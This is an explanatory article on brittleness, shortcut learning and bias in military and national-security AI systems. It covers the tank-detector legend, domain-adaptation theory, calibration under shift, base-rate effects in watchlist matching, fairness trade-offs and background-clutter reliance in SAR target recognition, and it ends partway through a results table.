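# Brittleness, Spurious Learning and Bias in Military and National Security AI

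## What brittleness, spurious learning and bias are, and why they matter more in security uses

Armed forces, intelligence services and border agencies increasingly use learned systems, which are software that engineers fit to example data instead of programming with explicit rules. These systems find vehicles in drone video, match faces against lists of wanted people and summarise reports for analysts. They also fail in three ways that ordinary software mostly does not. A system is brittle if it loses much of its accuracy when conditions change. It has learned spuriously if it passes its tests by using a pattern unrelated to the task, and it is biased if it errs more against some groups, places or forces than against others. One of these failures often causes another, but each needs its own kind of test.

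### The tank story

Teachers of computer science have long explained these failures with a story about tanks. In the version the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published in 1992, the US Army wanted a neural network (a learned system made of many simple connected units) to spot tanks half hidden in woods. Researchers photographed the woods with and without tanks, trained the network on some of the pictures and found that it sorted the others correctly. But it failed completely on new pictures taken in the same woods. Someone eventually noticed that the original tank pictures were taken on a sunny day and the empty ones on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

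Nobody has found a reliable source for this story. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects decades of retellings, which differ on the decade and country in which it happened, whether the tanks were real or plywood, and whether the network relied on weather, time of day or film development. *Detecting Tanks* (2015) points out that the Dreyfus brothers themselves called the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus dropped the word in a book published the same year as that account. The most likely origin is a question from the audience. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles in about 1963 and suggesting that a tank-finding network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone ever confirmed this. The talk may have been about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall on tanks in aerial photographs. Their project's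 image processing removed overall brightness, so their system probably could not have used that cue.

The story still works as an illustration. The network's reliance on shadows is spurious learning, and its failure on the new photographs is brittleness. Another version illustrates bias. In it, the network had to distinguish NATO tanks from Warsaw Pact tanks, but all the NATO tanks were photographed in Arizona sunshine and the others on grey winter steppes. A network that learned to tell them apart by the sky would mark NATO crews as enemies in cloudy northern Europe but not in a desert. In some other versions, the network fails on pictures from the original batch that were held back from training. That is overfitting, or memorising the training examples, and a routine test catches it.

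### What a routine test can detect

Engineers usually start building a learned system with examples that people have labelled, such as ten thousand aerial photographs marked "tank" or "no tank". They split the photographs at random into a training set and a test set. A training program adjusts the system's internal numbers until its answers match the labels in the training set, and the engineers then check its answers on the test set, which was not used in training. A system that has only memorised its training photographs will do badly on this test. But because the split is random, both sets contain the same cameras, seasons and places (in statistical terms, they come from the same distribution), so the test measures performance only under the conditions in which the photographs were collected.

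In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network could have told them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position. The test set had the same layout, so all three rules would have scored well, and the researchers could not have told from the score which one the network had learned. When they moved the shapes around, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to rely on position.

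A test set drawn from the same source as the training data can hide all three failures. It doesn't reveal brittleness because it contains no changed conditions. It also repeats the accidental patterns of the training data, so a system that relies on them still scores well. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives this as a reason why average accuracy overstates how well a system will generalise. Average accuracy can also hide bias, because errors on a small group barely change it. If one type of vehicle makes up 2 per cent of the test images and the system misses half of them, overall accuracy drops by only one percentage point, and if the test set contains no images of that vehicle, accuracy does not drop at all.

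In one documented medical case, a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. According to Geirhos and colleagues, it had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at that hospital to make its predictions.

Some checks for such problems take little effort. An engineer can withhold the part of the input that ought to matter and see whether a system still finds the answer. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake and genuine news, does this with probes that use only the metadata. If such a probe succeeds, the benchmark is suspect. Covering parts of a picture works on the same principle. In 2017, Henderson and Rothe found that blocking the sky in a photograph of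 a tank did not impair a standard image classifier's performance, but blocking the treads did.

Writers disagree about how often shortcuts ruin a working system. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that the danger is real but exaggerated. Engineers now vary brightness and colour during training, and they usually start from a network that has already learned from a million or more varied pictures, which makes the system less likely to learn shortcuts. The essay also cites a 2011 experiment in which a car detector's accuracy fell from 57 to 36 per cent when it moved from one public image collection to another. That is a large loss, but the detector had plainly learned something about cars. Geirhos and colleagues, however, argue that very large collections still contain many shortcuts. The disagreement depends partly on which data one has in mind. The reassuring argument relies on large,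 varied collections, and an agency's pictures of a rare enemy radar are likely to be few and similar.

### The terms, and three meanings of bias

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it encounters in use. Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance under such a shift, often without warning from the system. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, give the example of a target recogniser that excels in clear weather and fails in fog. They contrast this with mechanical equipment, which typically fails in predictable and repeatable ways.

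A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no stable link to it, and a shortcut is a spurious correlation that a system has learned to rely on. Suppose an agency's only pictures of an enemy missile launcher come from one satellite, while its pictures of ordinary lorries come from many sources. A system could learn to identify the launcher by the satellite's image grain, and would then miss it in drone footage. A system can also be brittle without relying on a shortcut, since fog can cause errors even when the system looks for the right features. And a shortcut can keep working for years if the pattern holds. Testing in new weather will therefore find some shortcuts and miss others. To find a particular shortcut, a tester needs data in which the pattern behind it no longer holds.

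Bias is systematic error that falls unevenly on groups, places or types of object. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) describes a system that checks a target area for civilians but fails to detect people in wheelchairs because its training data contained too few of them. An attack plan that relied on the system's count would expose those people to greater harm.

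The word "bias" has several meanings, and much of the argument about it comes from mixing them up. To a statistician, bias is error that leans one way and so does not cancel out over many measurements. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, points out that such error needs no prejudice or intent. A rangefinder that always reads ten metres short is biased in this sense but treats nobody unfairly. A common cause of statistical bias is unrepresentative data, meaning a sample that does not match the population or the places where the system will work. Bias can also mean unfair treatment, which is a moral or legal judgement about what happens to people as a result of such error.

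Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, trace the confusion over the word "bias" to different motives. Engineers who want reliability use the word neutrally, and may even want a system to be biased towards the conditions it will face. For example, a self-driving car trained on data from London will perform better in London. Writers who worry about discrimination treat bias as bad by definition. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that governments adopt something close to the second usage: skewed performance that leads to unjustifiably different behaviour according to race, gender, class and similar characteristics. This definition fits the concern that states have voiced in diplomatic talks, but it is less useful to testers, who also need a word for a detector that performs worse on one army's vehicles than on another's.

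A system can fit one of the three meanings without fitting all of them. Software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph often mistakes young boys for girls and older women for men. Schwartz and colleagues attribute such errors partly to unrepresentative training data, but also to differences between male and female faces that vary with age and ethnic group, so a better sample might narrow the gap in accuracy between groups without closing it. Bruun and Bo give an opposite example, a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status. Even if fighters did use such cards more than other people, and the data recorded this accurately, the system would still put migrant workers under suspicion, because many of them use the cards too.

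### Where agencies use learned systems

Target recognition is the automatic detection and classification of military objects in images, radar or video. The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage, and Palantir later built it into a full command platform, the Maven Smart System. The software draws yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

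Maven is also a decision-support system, meaning software that ranks, recommends or summarises for a person who makes the final decision. One component proposes which weapon to assign to which target. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the number of Maven users had doubled from about 50,000 in January 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran.

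Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon system, it selects and engages targets without further human action. A misidentification therefore does harm directly, whereas a bad recommendation from a decision-support system does harm only if a user acts on it.

Face recognition software compares a face in a photograph or video with stored images. At a border gate, it can check a traveller's face against their passport picture. Police and intelligence services can also use it to check faces against a watchlist of people they are looking for, and a false match may lead officers to stop or detain the wrong person.

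The newest large-scale use is the chatbot, which runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. The Pentagon launched its chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, and Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that more than two million people were using it weekly by September 2026. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* lists early uses that include writing memos, slides and award packages, doing research, and analyzing files and drone footage. Some officials worried about invented answers and amplified biases. An invented sentence in an intelligence summary could shape what a commander believes about an enemy, which is more serious than an embarrassing error in an award citation.

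### What makes security settings harder

Military AI systems often have the least data on the cases that matter most. An army can photograph thousands of its own vehicles but may hold only a few images of a new enemy system. Delzer and Bender, who write mainly about medicine and similar fields, explain that scarce data makes one shortcut more likely to dominate what a system learns. It also leaves too few unusual examples in the validation data to show which version of the system is best. Changes in location cause problems too. A vision system trained mostly on desert terrain may struggle in jungle, and planners cannot always know years ahead which terrain it will be used in.

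In security uses, an enemy can also study how a detector behaves and look for ways to deceive it. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the US Naval Institute, dispute an American general's remark that software could surely beat a gunner who must identify 90 per cent of vehicles on flash cards. They grant that software might do better on flash cards, but a battlefield adds dirt on the lens, broken video and deliberate deception. Training on one kind of image distortion did not make the systems of the time better at handling other kinds. Adding sensors may not solve the problem, because each one gives an enemy another input to manipulate.

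Secrecy excludes many of the people who find faults in civilian products. Outside researchers who can test a commercial face-recognition service cannot normally test a classified target recogniser. Secrecy also restricts developers. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said at the conference Harper covered that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. Secrecy may also have contributed to the tank story. Kanal remembered his project as a success, but the Army classified the final reports, so nobody could publish the results that might have stopped the rumour.

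In security uses, feedback on whether a system was right comes late or never. An online shop can see within seconds whether a customer clicked on its suggestion, but after an air strike the evidence may lie under rubble in hostile territory. A watchlist system that misses a wanted person produces no record of the miss. Stanley said that operational users rework Maven's processes to improve them. This is a form of feedback, but it cannot replace reliable knowledge of who or what was at the target.

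Errors also do more harm in security uses, and speed multiplies them. If 5 per cent of 13,000 target identifications were wrong, there would be 650 mistakes in 38 days. The 5 per cent is an assumption, not an estimate of Maven's real error rate, but it shows why a rate that would be acceptable in retail might be intolerable here. The damage can also spread beyond the people at the target. A policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a poorly trained or insecure system could feed bad information to leaders in a crisis and lead them to escalate unintentionally.

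Agencies commonly rely on a human operator to catch these errors. Automation bias, people's tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, weakens this check most when operators have little time and the machine has usually been right before.

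## What theory predicts about these failures

### Training rewards any cue that works

Training aims to bring down a system's average error over the training set. For n examples with inputs x and labels y, the training program looks for the model f that minimises

(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where the loss is a penalty for a wrong or hesitant answer. Nothing in this sum depends on why an answer is right. If the colour of the ground lowers the average more than the outline of a turret does, training favours the ground.

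Suppose an army trains a detector to tell tanks from lorries, using equal numbers of each. Vehicle shape gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time at every site. Background gives the right answer 98 per cent of the time in the training pictures, because nearly all the tanks stood on grass and nearly all the lorries on roads. At a new site, most of the tanks are on roads and most of the lorries are on grass, so background gives the right answer only 10 per cent of the time. If training selects the cue that produces fewer errors on the training pictures, the detector will use background. It will score 98 per cent on a routine test and 10 per cent at the new site, while a detector that used shape would score 90 per cent on both.

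Combining the two cues does not help if their errors are independent. Background is right 49 times for each time it is wrong, and shape only 9 times. When the two disagree in the training pictures, background is therefore more than five times as likely to be right, so the best possible rule for those pictures gives the same answers as background alone. The learner has fitted its data correctly, but different data would change the result. If pictures from places like the new site made up more than about 9 per cent of the training set, background's accuracy would drop below 90 per cent and shape would become the better single cue.

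Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved a related result for linear regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs. They treated each picture as an object plus a background, such as a boat on blue water. To measure reliance on the background, they replaced the boat with an unrelated object, kept the water, and checked how far the output still followed the label "boat". Engineers usually add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, and tune its strength to get the lowest error on test data that resembles the training data. Under the paper's assumptions, the best strength lies in a range where reliance on the background is above zero and still rising as the penalty gets stronger. Tuning for the lowest test error therefore produces a model that relies partly on the background, which helps as long as boats in the test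 pictures also tend to be on blue water.

### A limit on the error in a new place

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do when it moves from the data it learned from (the source) to different data (the target):

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

A further term allows for the limited number of pictures and shrinks as that number grows.

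If an army trains a detector in the desert and sends it to the jungle, the source error is the detector's error rate on desert pictures, which a routine test measures. The divergence expresses how different the two places look to models of the kind in use. Any two such models may disagree with each other more often in one place than in the other, and half the divergence is the largest such gap for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of desert error and jungle error that any single model of this kind can achieve. It is large if no single model can do well in both places, as might happen if a white pickup truck belongs to a militia in one country and to an aid agency in the other.

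Each term of the bound can be calculated for the tank detector if shape and background are the only two models available. They disagree on 11.6 per cent of the training pictures and 82 per cent of the pictures at the new site, so half the divergence is 70.4 percentage points. The shape model has the lowest combined error, with 10 per cent in each place, so λ is 20 points. For the background detector, the bound is 2 + 70.4 + 20, or 92.4 per cent, close to its true error of 90 per cent. For the shape detector, the bound is 100.4 per cent, which excludes no possible error rate, even though the true error is only 10 per cent. The bound correctly indicates that a detector could fail badly at the new site, but it does not help in choosing the safe one.

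An army can't compute the bound before it deploys. Estimating the divergence requires pictures from the jungle, though they don't need labels. An engineer can train a classifier to tell desert pictures from jungle pictures, and the more accurate it is, the larger the divergence. But planners who don't know where the next war will be have no such pictures, and estimating λ requires labelled ones. Some later methods try to make the two domains look alike to the model, but *Identifiability Conditions for Domain Adaptation* (2022) points out that their guarantees also contain terms that nobody can estimate without labels from the target. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that adaptation can fail even when the divergence is zero, as it would if the same pickup trucks appeared in both countries under different owners.

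Corrections that rely on unlabelled pictures carry their own risk. A common one gives extra weight to training examples that resemble the new site. Ben David, Lu and colleagues showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that this reweighting can greatly improve results on one task and badly damage them on another, even when the two tasks look identical in all the available data. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. They also identified settings in which unlabelled target samples provably help and most of the sample needs no labels. That is mildly encouraging for armies, whose drones collect far more footage than analysts can label.

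### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that two copies of a system trained in the same way often do not fail in the same way. This suggests that the data alone does not cause these failures. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere.

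The paper illustrates this with an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Growth of 0.1 a day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.2 with D = 10, so early case counts cannot distinguish the two pairs, even though the pairs imply different epidemics. In the paper's simulation, two sets of values that matched the observed cases equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

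The same thing happens in image recognition. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard classifier, ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training such as the starting weights. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. A larger model, first trained on a much bigger image collection, averaged 55.5 per cent on the pixelated pictures, but its copies still varied about nine times as much on these as on ordinary pictures.

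For a military buyer, this means that a test result applies only to the trained copy that was tested, not to the design. If a contractor retrains a detector and the new copy gets the same score on the acceptance test, it may still handle fog differently from the old one.

### Why networks prefer simple cues

Networks tend to learn simple rules over equally good complex ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment that Shah and colleagues published in 2020. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, either a 0 to a car or a 1 to a truck, so either half was enough to give the right answer. Every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the vehicle made no difference. The 2026 paper found networks that do use the vehicle, so the preference comes from ordinary training rather than from a limit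 on what a network can represent.

Networks keep relying on shortcuts partly because training adjusts them most on the examples they get wrong. Once a shortcut gives confident, correct answers on most of the training set, those examples produce almost no further adjustment, according to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025). The network then has little left to learn the true cue from, and it can simply memorise the examples where the shortcut fails.

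LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed this process mathematically in a small network. The right answer depends on whether two inputs match, so neither is useful alone. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the right answer in all but a small share of examples. At first the weights for both the shortcut and the true rule can grow exponentially, but the shortcut gets a much larger head start. Once it dominates, it holds back learning of the true rule. The proof covers the case in which exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. The network then approaches 100 per cent accuracy on ordinary examples and zero on the exceptions, even with enough data to have learned the true rule without the shortcut present.

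Simulations suggest that the network eventually learns the true rule if exceptions to the shortcut remain a large enough fixed share of the data, although it also keeps the shortcut in a separate group of units. In one simulation with 100 inputs, the true rule remained suppressed even though one example in ten contradicted the shortcut, so the 9 per cent threshold in the tank example may be too low for a real network.

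Networks can rely on a simple cue even when it predicts less well than more complex ones. On tasks that depend on texture, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks relied on a few coarse patterns, although the many fine ones carried more information about the answer. The training algorithm also affects which cues a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared standard gradient descent, which picks up the dominant cue first, with Muon, an algorithm that learns several cues at once. The task was to read digits in images that also contained a misleading pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint and Muon did better when it was bright, so an engineer who doesn't know how strong the shortcut is cannot tell which algorithm is safer.

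### Why confidence can stay high

A brittle system would do less harm if its confidence fell along with its accuracy. In a well-calibrated system the two match, so about 80 per cent of the detections it marks "80 per cent" are correct. But a classifier calculates its confidence from cues in the picture, using a formula fixed in training, and the formula doesn't check whether those cues are still reliable. The tank detector can learn that grass means a tank with 98 per cent confidence. The grass looks the same at the new site, so the detector still reports 98 per cent confidence there, although only 10 per cent of its detections are correct.

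*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) derives the gap between confidence and accuracy for a simple network that works on linked data, such as records of who phones whom. The network turns a score t into a confidence σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). After a shift, its true accuracy is σ(κt), where κ depends on how noisy the data is and how often linked items belong to the same class. If κ is 0.5, a score of 4 still gives 98 per cent confidence, but accuracy is 88 per cent. Multiplying every score by κ would correct the confidence, but κ is hard to find without labels from the new conditions. The paper proposes a method, but describes estimating accuracy without labels as the remaining bottleneck.

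*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), a large early comparison, found that calibration got worse under shift even where accuracy partly held up, according to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026). Newer image classifiers do better. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three recent designs and three older ones on 97 altered versions of a standard image collection. Shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in all of them. The older models were already overconfident and became extremely so, while the recent ones had been underconfident on familiar images and mostly ended up well calibrated or slightly overconfident.

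Temperature scaling, the usual repair, can undo this advantage. It divides all of a model's scores by one number, which engineers choose using familiar data. For ConvNeXt, a recent model, it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy on familiar pictures from 9.4 to 1.6 percentage points. For EVA, another model, it widened the gap on the most heavily corrupted pictures by 3.4 points. An agency that recalibrates a system at home may thus remove caution that the system needs abroad. Hekler and colleagues also found that findings from web photographs transferred poorly to medical scans, so they may transfer poorly to radar or infrared too. Calibration can differ even between copies of one system. D'Amour and colleagues compared two copies of an eye-disease classifier and found that their calibration was nearly identical on four familiar types of camera but clearly different on a fifth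 that neither had seen.

### Whether scale removes shortcuts

Larger training sets often improve performance on unfamiliar data. In document search, *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that robustness to unfamiliar material improved with data size according to a power law, and that extra data improved it more than ordinary performance. But a model's average performance can improve while it still relies on a particular shortcut.

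Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of when more data helps in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description's length is the number of bits needed to write down a rule, plus extra bits for each example the rule predicts imperfectly. With little data, the length of the rule matters most, so a crude rule gives the shortest description. As data grows, a more complex rule that predicts better saves enough bits across the examples to make the total description shorter.

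Suppose, using invented numbers, that a background rule needs 100 bits plus 0.5 bits per example, and a shape rule needs 1,000 bits plus 0.1 per example. A third rule, which recognises each training site from fine details and applies what was usual there, needs 10,000 bits plus 0.02 per example. The background rule needs the fewest bits up to 2,250 examples, the shape rule from there to 112,500, and the site-specific rule beyond that. The site-specific rule may fail at any site it has not seen. Marty and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with small watermarks, and the networks moved between cues in the order the theory predicts. An army with 40 pictures of a new enemy radar would be in the background rule's range, while one with millions of pictures of its own vehicles at a handful of bases might be in the site-specific rule's range.

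More data may also fail to help if it is collected in narrow batches. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) proves that shortcuts arise when a data set combines parts that vary little internally but differ greatly from one another. An archive of footage from several exercises, each with its own vehicles, camera and terrain, would fit that description.

Larger models do not reliably solve the problem either. Bombari and Mondelli showed that one type of model with far more parameters than examples behaves like linear regression with a penalty on large weights, even when the engineer sets the penalty to zero, so it can still rely partly on the background. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. All three picked up accidental patterns, such as giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian.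 The smallest followed the patterns most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) also reported no improvement as models grew from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, though these models are tiny by current standards.

The results for and against scale are compatible if the benefit depends on the variety of the data. A larger dataset weakens a shortcut when it adds enough examples that contradict the shortcut. Training the tank detector on ten times as many pictures of tanks on grass would not make it rely less on the grass.

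### Rare targets and false alarms

A system can also perform poorly in use even when its error rates are exactly as advertised. Suppose cameras at railway stations scan 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are on a watchlist. The software recognises 99 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, which is its false positive rate. It therefore flags 99 wanted people and about 1,000 others, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 9 per cent. Officers who stopped everyone it flagged would stop about ten innocent people for each wanted one.

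The cause is the base rate, the share of people scanned who are actually wanted. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When b is tiny, precision depends mainly on the false positive rate. In the station example, perfect detection would add one correct match and leave precision at 9 per cent. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01 per cent would raise precision to about 50 per cent, though confirming a rate that low requires a very large test. Searching a smaller group also raises precision. If intelligence had narrowed the crowd to 10,000 people, including all 100 wanted people, the original software would produce 99 correct flags and about 10 false ones, a precision of 91 per cent.

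Precision measured in a test therefore means little unless the tester also reports the base rate. On a test set in which half the faces belong to wanted people, the same software would have a precision of 99.9 per cent. The same problem arises when software searches satellite images for missile launchers, because nearly every square kilometre is empty.

### When fairness measures conflict

Base rates also create a problem for anyone who wants a system to treat two groups equally. Imagine software that picks out travellers for questioning about smuggling. It catches 80 per cent of smugglers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other travellers, and these rates are the same in both groups. But 10 per cent of group A are smugglers, against 30 per cent of group B. (Real rates would be far lower, but the logic is the same.)

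| Per 1,000 travellers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers | 100 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 240 |
| False flags | 90 | 70 |
| Precision | 47% | 77% |

An innocent traveller has the same 10 per cent chance of being flagged in either group, so the software is fair by one standard. It is unfair by another, because more than half the flags in group A are wrong, compared with fewer than a quarter in group B. An agency could make flags equally likely to be correct in both groups by cutting group A's false positive rate to about 2.6 per cent without changing the detection rate. Innocent travellers in group B would then be nearly four times as likely to be flagged as those in group A.

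This conflict is general, though it came to notice in a dispute over scores that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that several proposed fairness criteria cannot all hold when groups reoffend at different rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg et al., 2016) proved a similar result for three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the predicted outcome get the same average score in every group, and so do people who do not have it. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

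Better engineering can reduce errors in both groups and close the kind of gaps in error rates that audits have measured, but an agency still has to choose between the two standards. That choice depends on whether the agency cares more about the risk to an innocent person or about how far an officer can trust a flag, and the agency has to choose openly if others are to judge its decision. The base rates may also be unreliable. If officers have searched group B more often, records will show more smugglers in that group even if both groups smuggle at the same rate.

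### What theory leaves open

None of this theory gives the size of the effect in a particular system. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof covers a two-layer network and a shortcut whose exceptions the researchers can count. A modern target recogniser has many more layers, and nobody can count the exceptions to a shortcut they have not noticed.

Researchers also define spurious features in different ways. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls part of an input spurious if it adds information about the answer beyond what the core part provides during training, but adds none in use. In Bombari and Mondelli's set-up, the background adds nothing once the object is known, even during training. Blue water behind a clearly visible boat is spurious by Bombari and Mondelli's definition but not by the first. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*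 (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition. Two laboratories could therefore examine the same detector and disagree about how much it relies on shortcuts. To measure that reliance, a buyer needs a test on the system itself that changes one cue and keeps the rest fixed, as researchers have done with the backgrounds of radar images.

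## Laboratory and field tests of target recognition

### Radar images and the MSTAR benchmark

The clearest tests of background shortcuts in target recognition use radar images. A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) on an aircraft or satellite sends out microwave pulses and records their echoes. A computer combines the echoes from many points along the flight path into a much sharper image than the antenna could produce from one spot. The method works at night and in any weather. A tank appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the pulses could not reach. The grass or soil around it appears as a grainy texture that engineers call clutter. An untrained person cannot tell one vehicle from another in these images, which is one reason armies want software for the job. It also makes it hard for people to notice when the software uses the wrong cue.

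The standard benchmark is MSTAR, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released in the late 1990s. It covers ten military vehicles, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. In the usual test, a network learns from images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal (the depression angle) and then identifies the vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees.

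Modern networks correctly identify about 99 per cent of the vehicles in the MSTAR benchmark. But the training and test images show the same individual vehicles on the same kind of flat grassland, from almost the same height, so the score is weak evidence of how well the networks would work in other conditions. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) ranks recognition methods by their MSTAR results but also points out the benchmark's weaknesses.

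### Evidence that networks use the ground

In 2004 and 2005, Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using the background clutter, which was the same in the training and test images. They warned against expecting similar scores in real conditions. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) recounts this work and similar later findings. One network trained on clutter alone identified more than 40 per cent of the vehicles correctly, compared with 10 per cent expected from guessing. Another network, with 97.6 per cent accuracy on whole images, relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles.

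In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2021), Belloni, Aouf and colleagues tested which parts of an image a trained network needed to identify a vehicle. Using a map of the vehicle, its shadow and the ground clutter in every MSTAR image, they blacked out each area of the test images in turn. The network's accuracy fell from 98 per cent on whole images to 27 per cent with the vehicle hidden, and almost as far, to 33 per cent, with the clutter hidden.

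Accuracy varied widely between vehicles. Given only the vehicle, the network recognised 99 per cent of images of the ZSU-234, an air-defence vehicle, but only 6 per cent of images of the BTR-70, a troop carrier. Given only the clutter, it recognised 70 per cent of the BTR-70 images and 4 per cent of the ZSU-234 images. One system can thus recognise some vehicles by their own features and others by their background.

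These figures probably overstate the network's reliance on the ground. Belloni and colleagues trained the network on whole images, so an image with a large black area was unlike anything in its training data, and the black area itself may have caused some of the errors. The clutter may also contain information about the vehicle. Some pulses bounce between the vehicle and the ground before they return, which leaves traces of the vehicle's shape in the surrounding pixels.

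Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured reliance on clutter with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result among the players. They treated the vehicle, its shadow and the ground clutter as the players. They replaced these regions with faint noise in every combination and recorded how much, on average, restoring each one raised the score for the correct vehicle. Across eight networks, clutter received between 27 and 50 per cent of the credit, and in the four largest it received more than the vehicle did. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2 per cent, also relied most on clutter.

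Li and colleagues found that differences in brightness partly explain how the surrounding grass can reveal a vehicle's type. Even on flat grassland, the height, density and moisture of the vegetation change how strongly the ground reflects radar. The ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the ground's therefore differed from one vehicle type to the next, and these differences were much the same in the training and test images. When the researchers adjusted the background clutter so that all the vehicles had similar ratios, the networks relied on the clutter less, but the larger networks still used its texture, which the adjustment had not changed.

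By contrast, *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) applied three tools that highlight the influential parts of an image and reported that its MSTAR network relied only on the vehicle. This result and the earlier ones can all be correct, because MSTAR images contain enough information to identify a vehicle from either the vehicle itself or the rest of the image, and small differences in training can decide which one a network uses. A buyer therefore has to test the particular network being sold.

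### Recognition with the vehicle removed

Shaya's paper examined whether newer data and models had solved the problem. The newer data came from ATRNet-STAR, a benchmark designed to avoid MSTAR's reliance on a single grass field. It has about 97,000 distinct images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, including cars, buses and trucks, in five kinds of scene and at four depression angles.

Shaya drew a square around the vehicle in each image, then made a background-only version by blacking out everything inside the square and a vehicle-only version by blacking out everything outside it. The square was the same size in every image of a set, so it could not reveal how large the vehicle was. Shaya trained a separate network on each version and tested it on images masked the same way, which avoids the problem of unfamiliar black patches in Belloni and colleagues' test. Each network was a ConvNeXt-Small,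 an image classifier pretrained on ordinary photographs. Each result is an average over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle square only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
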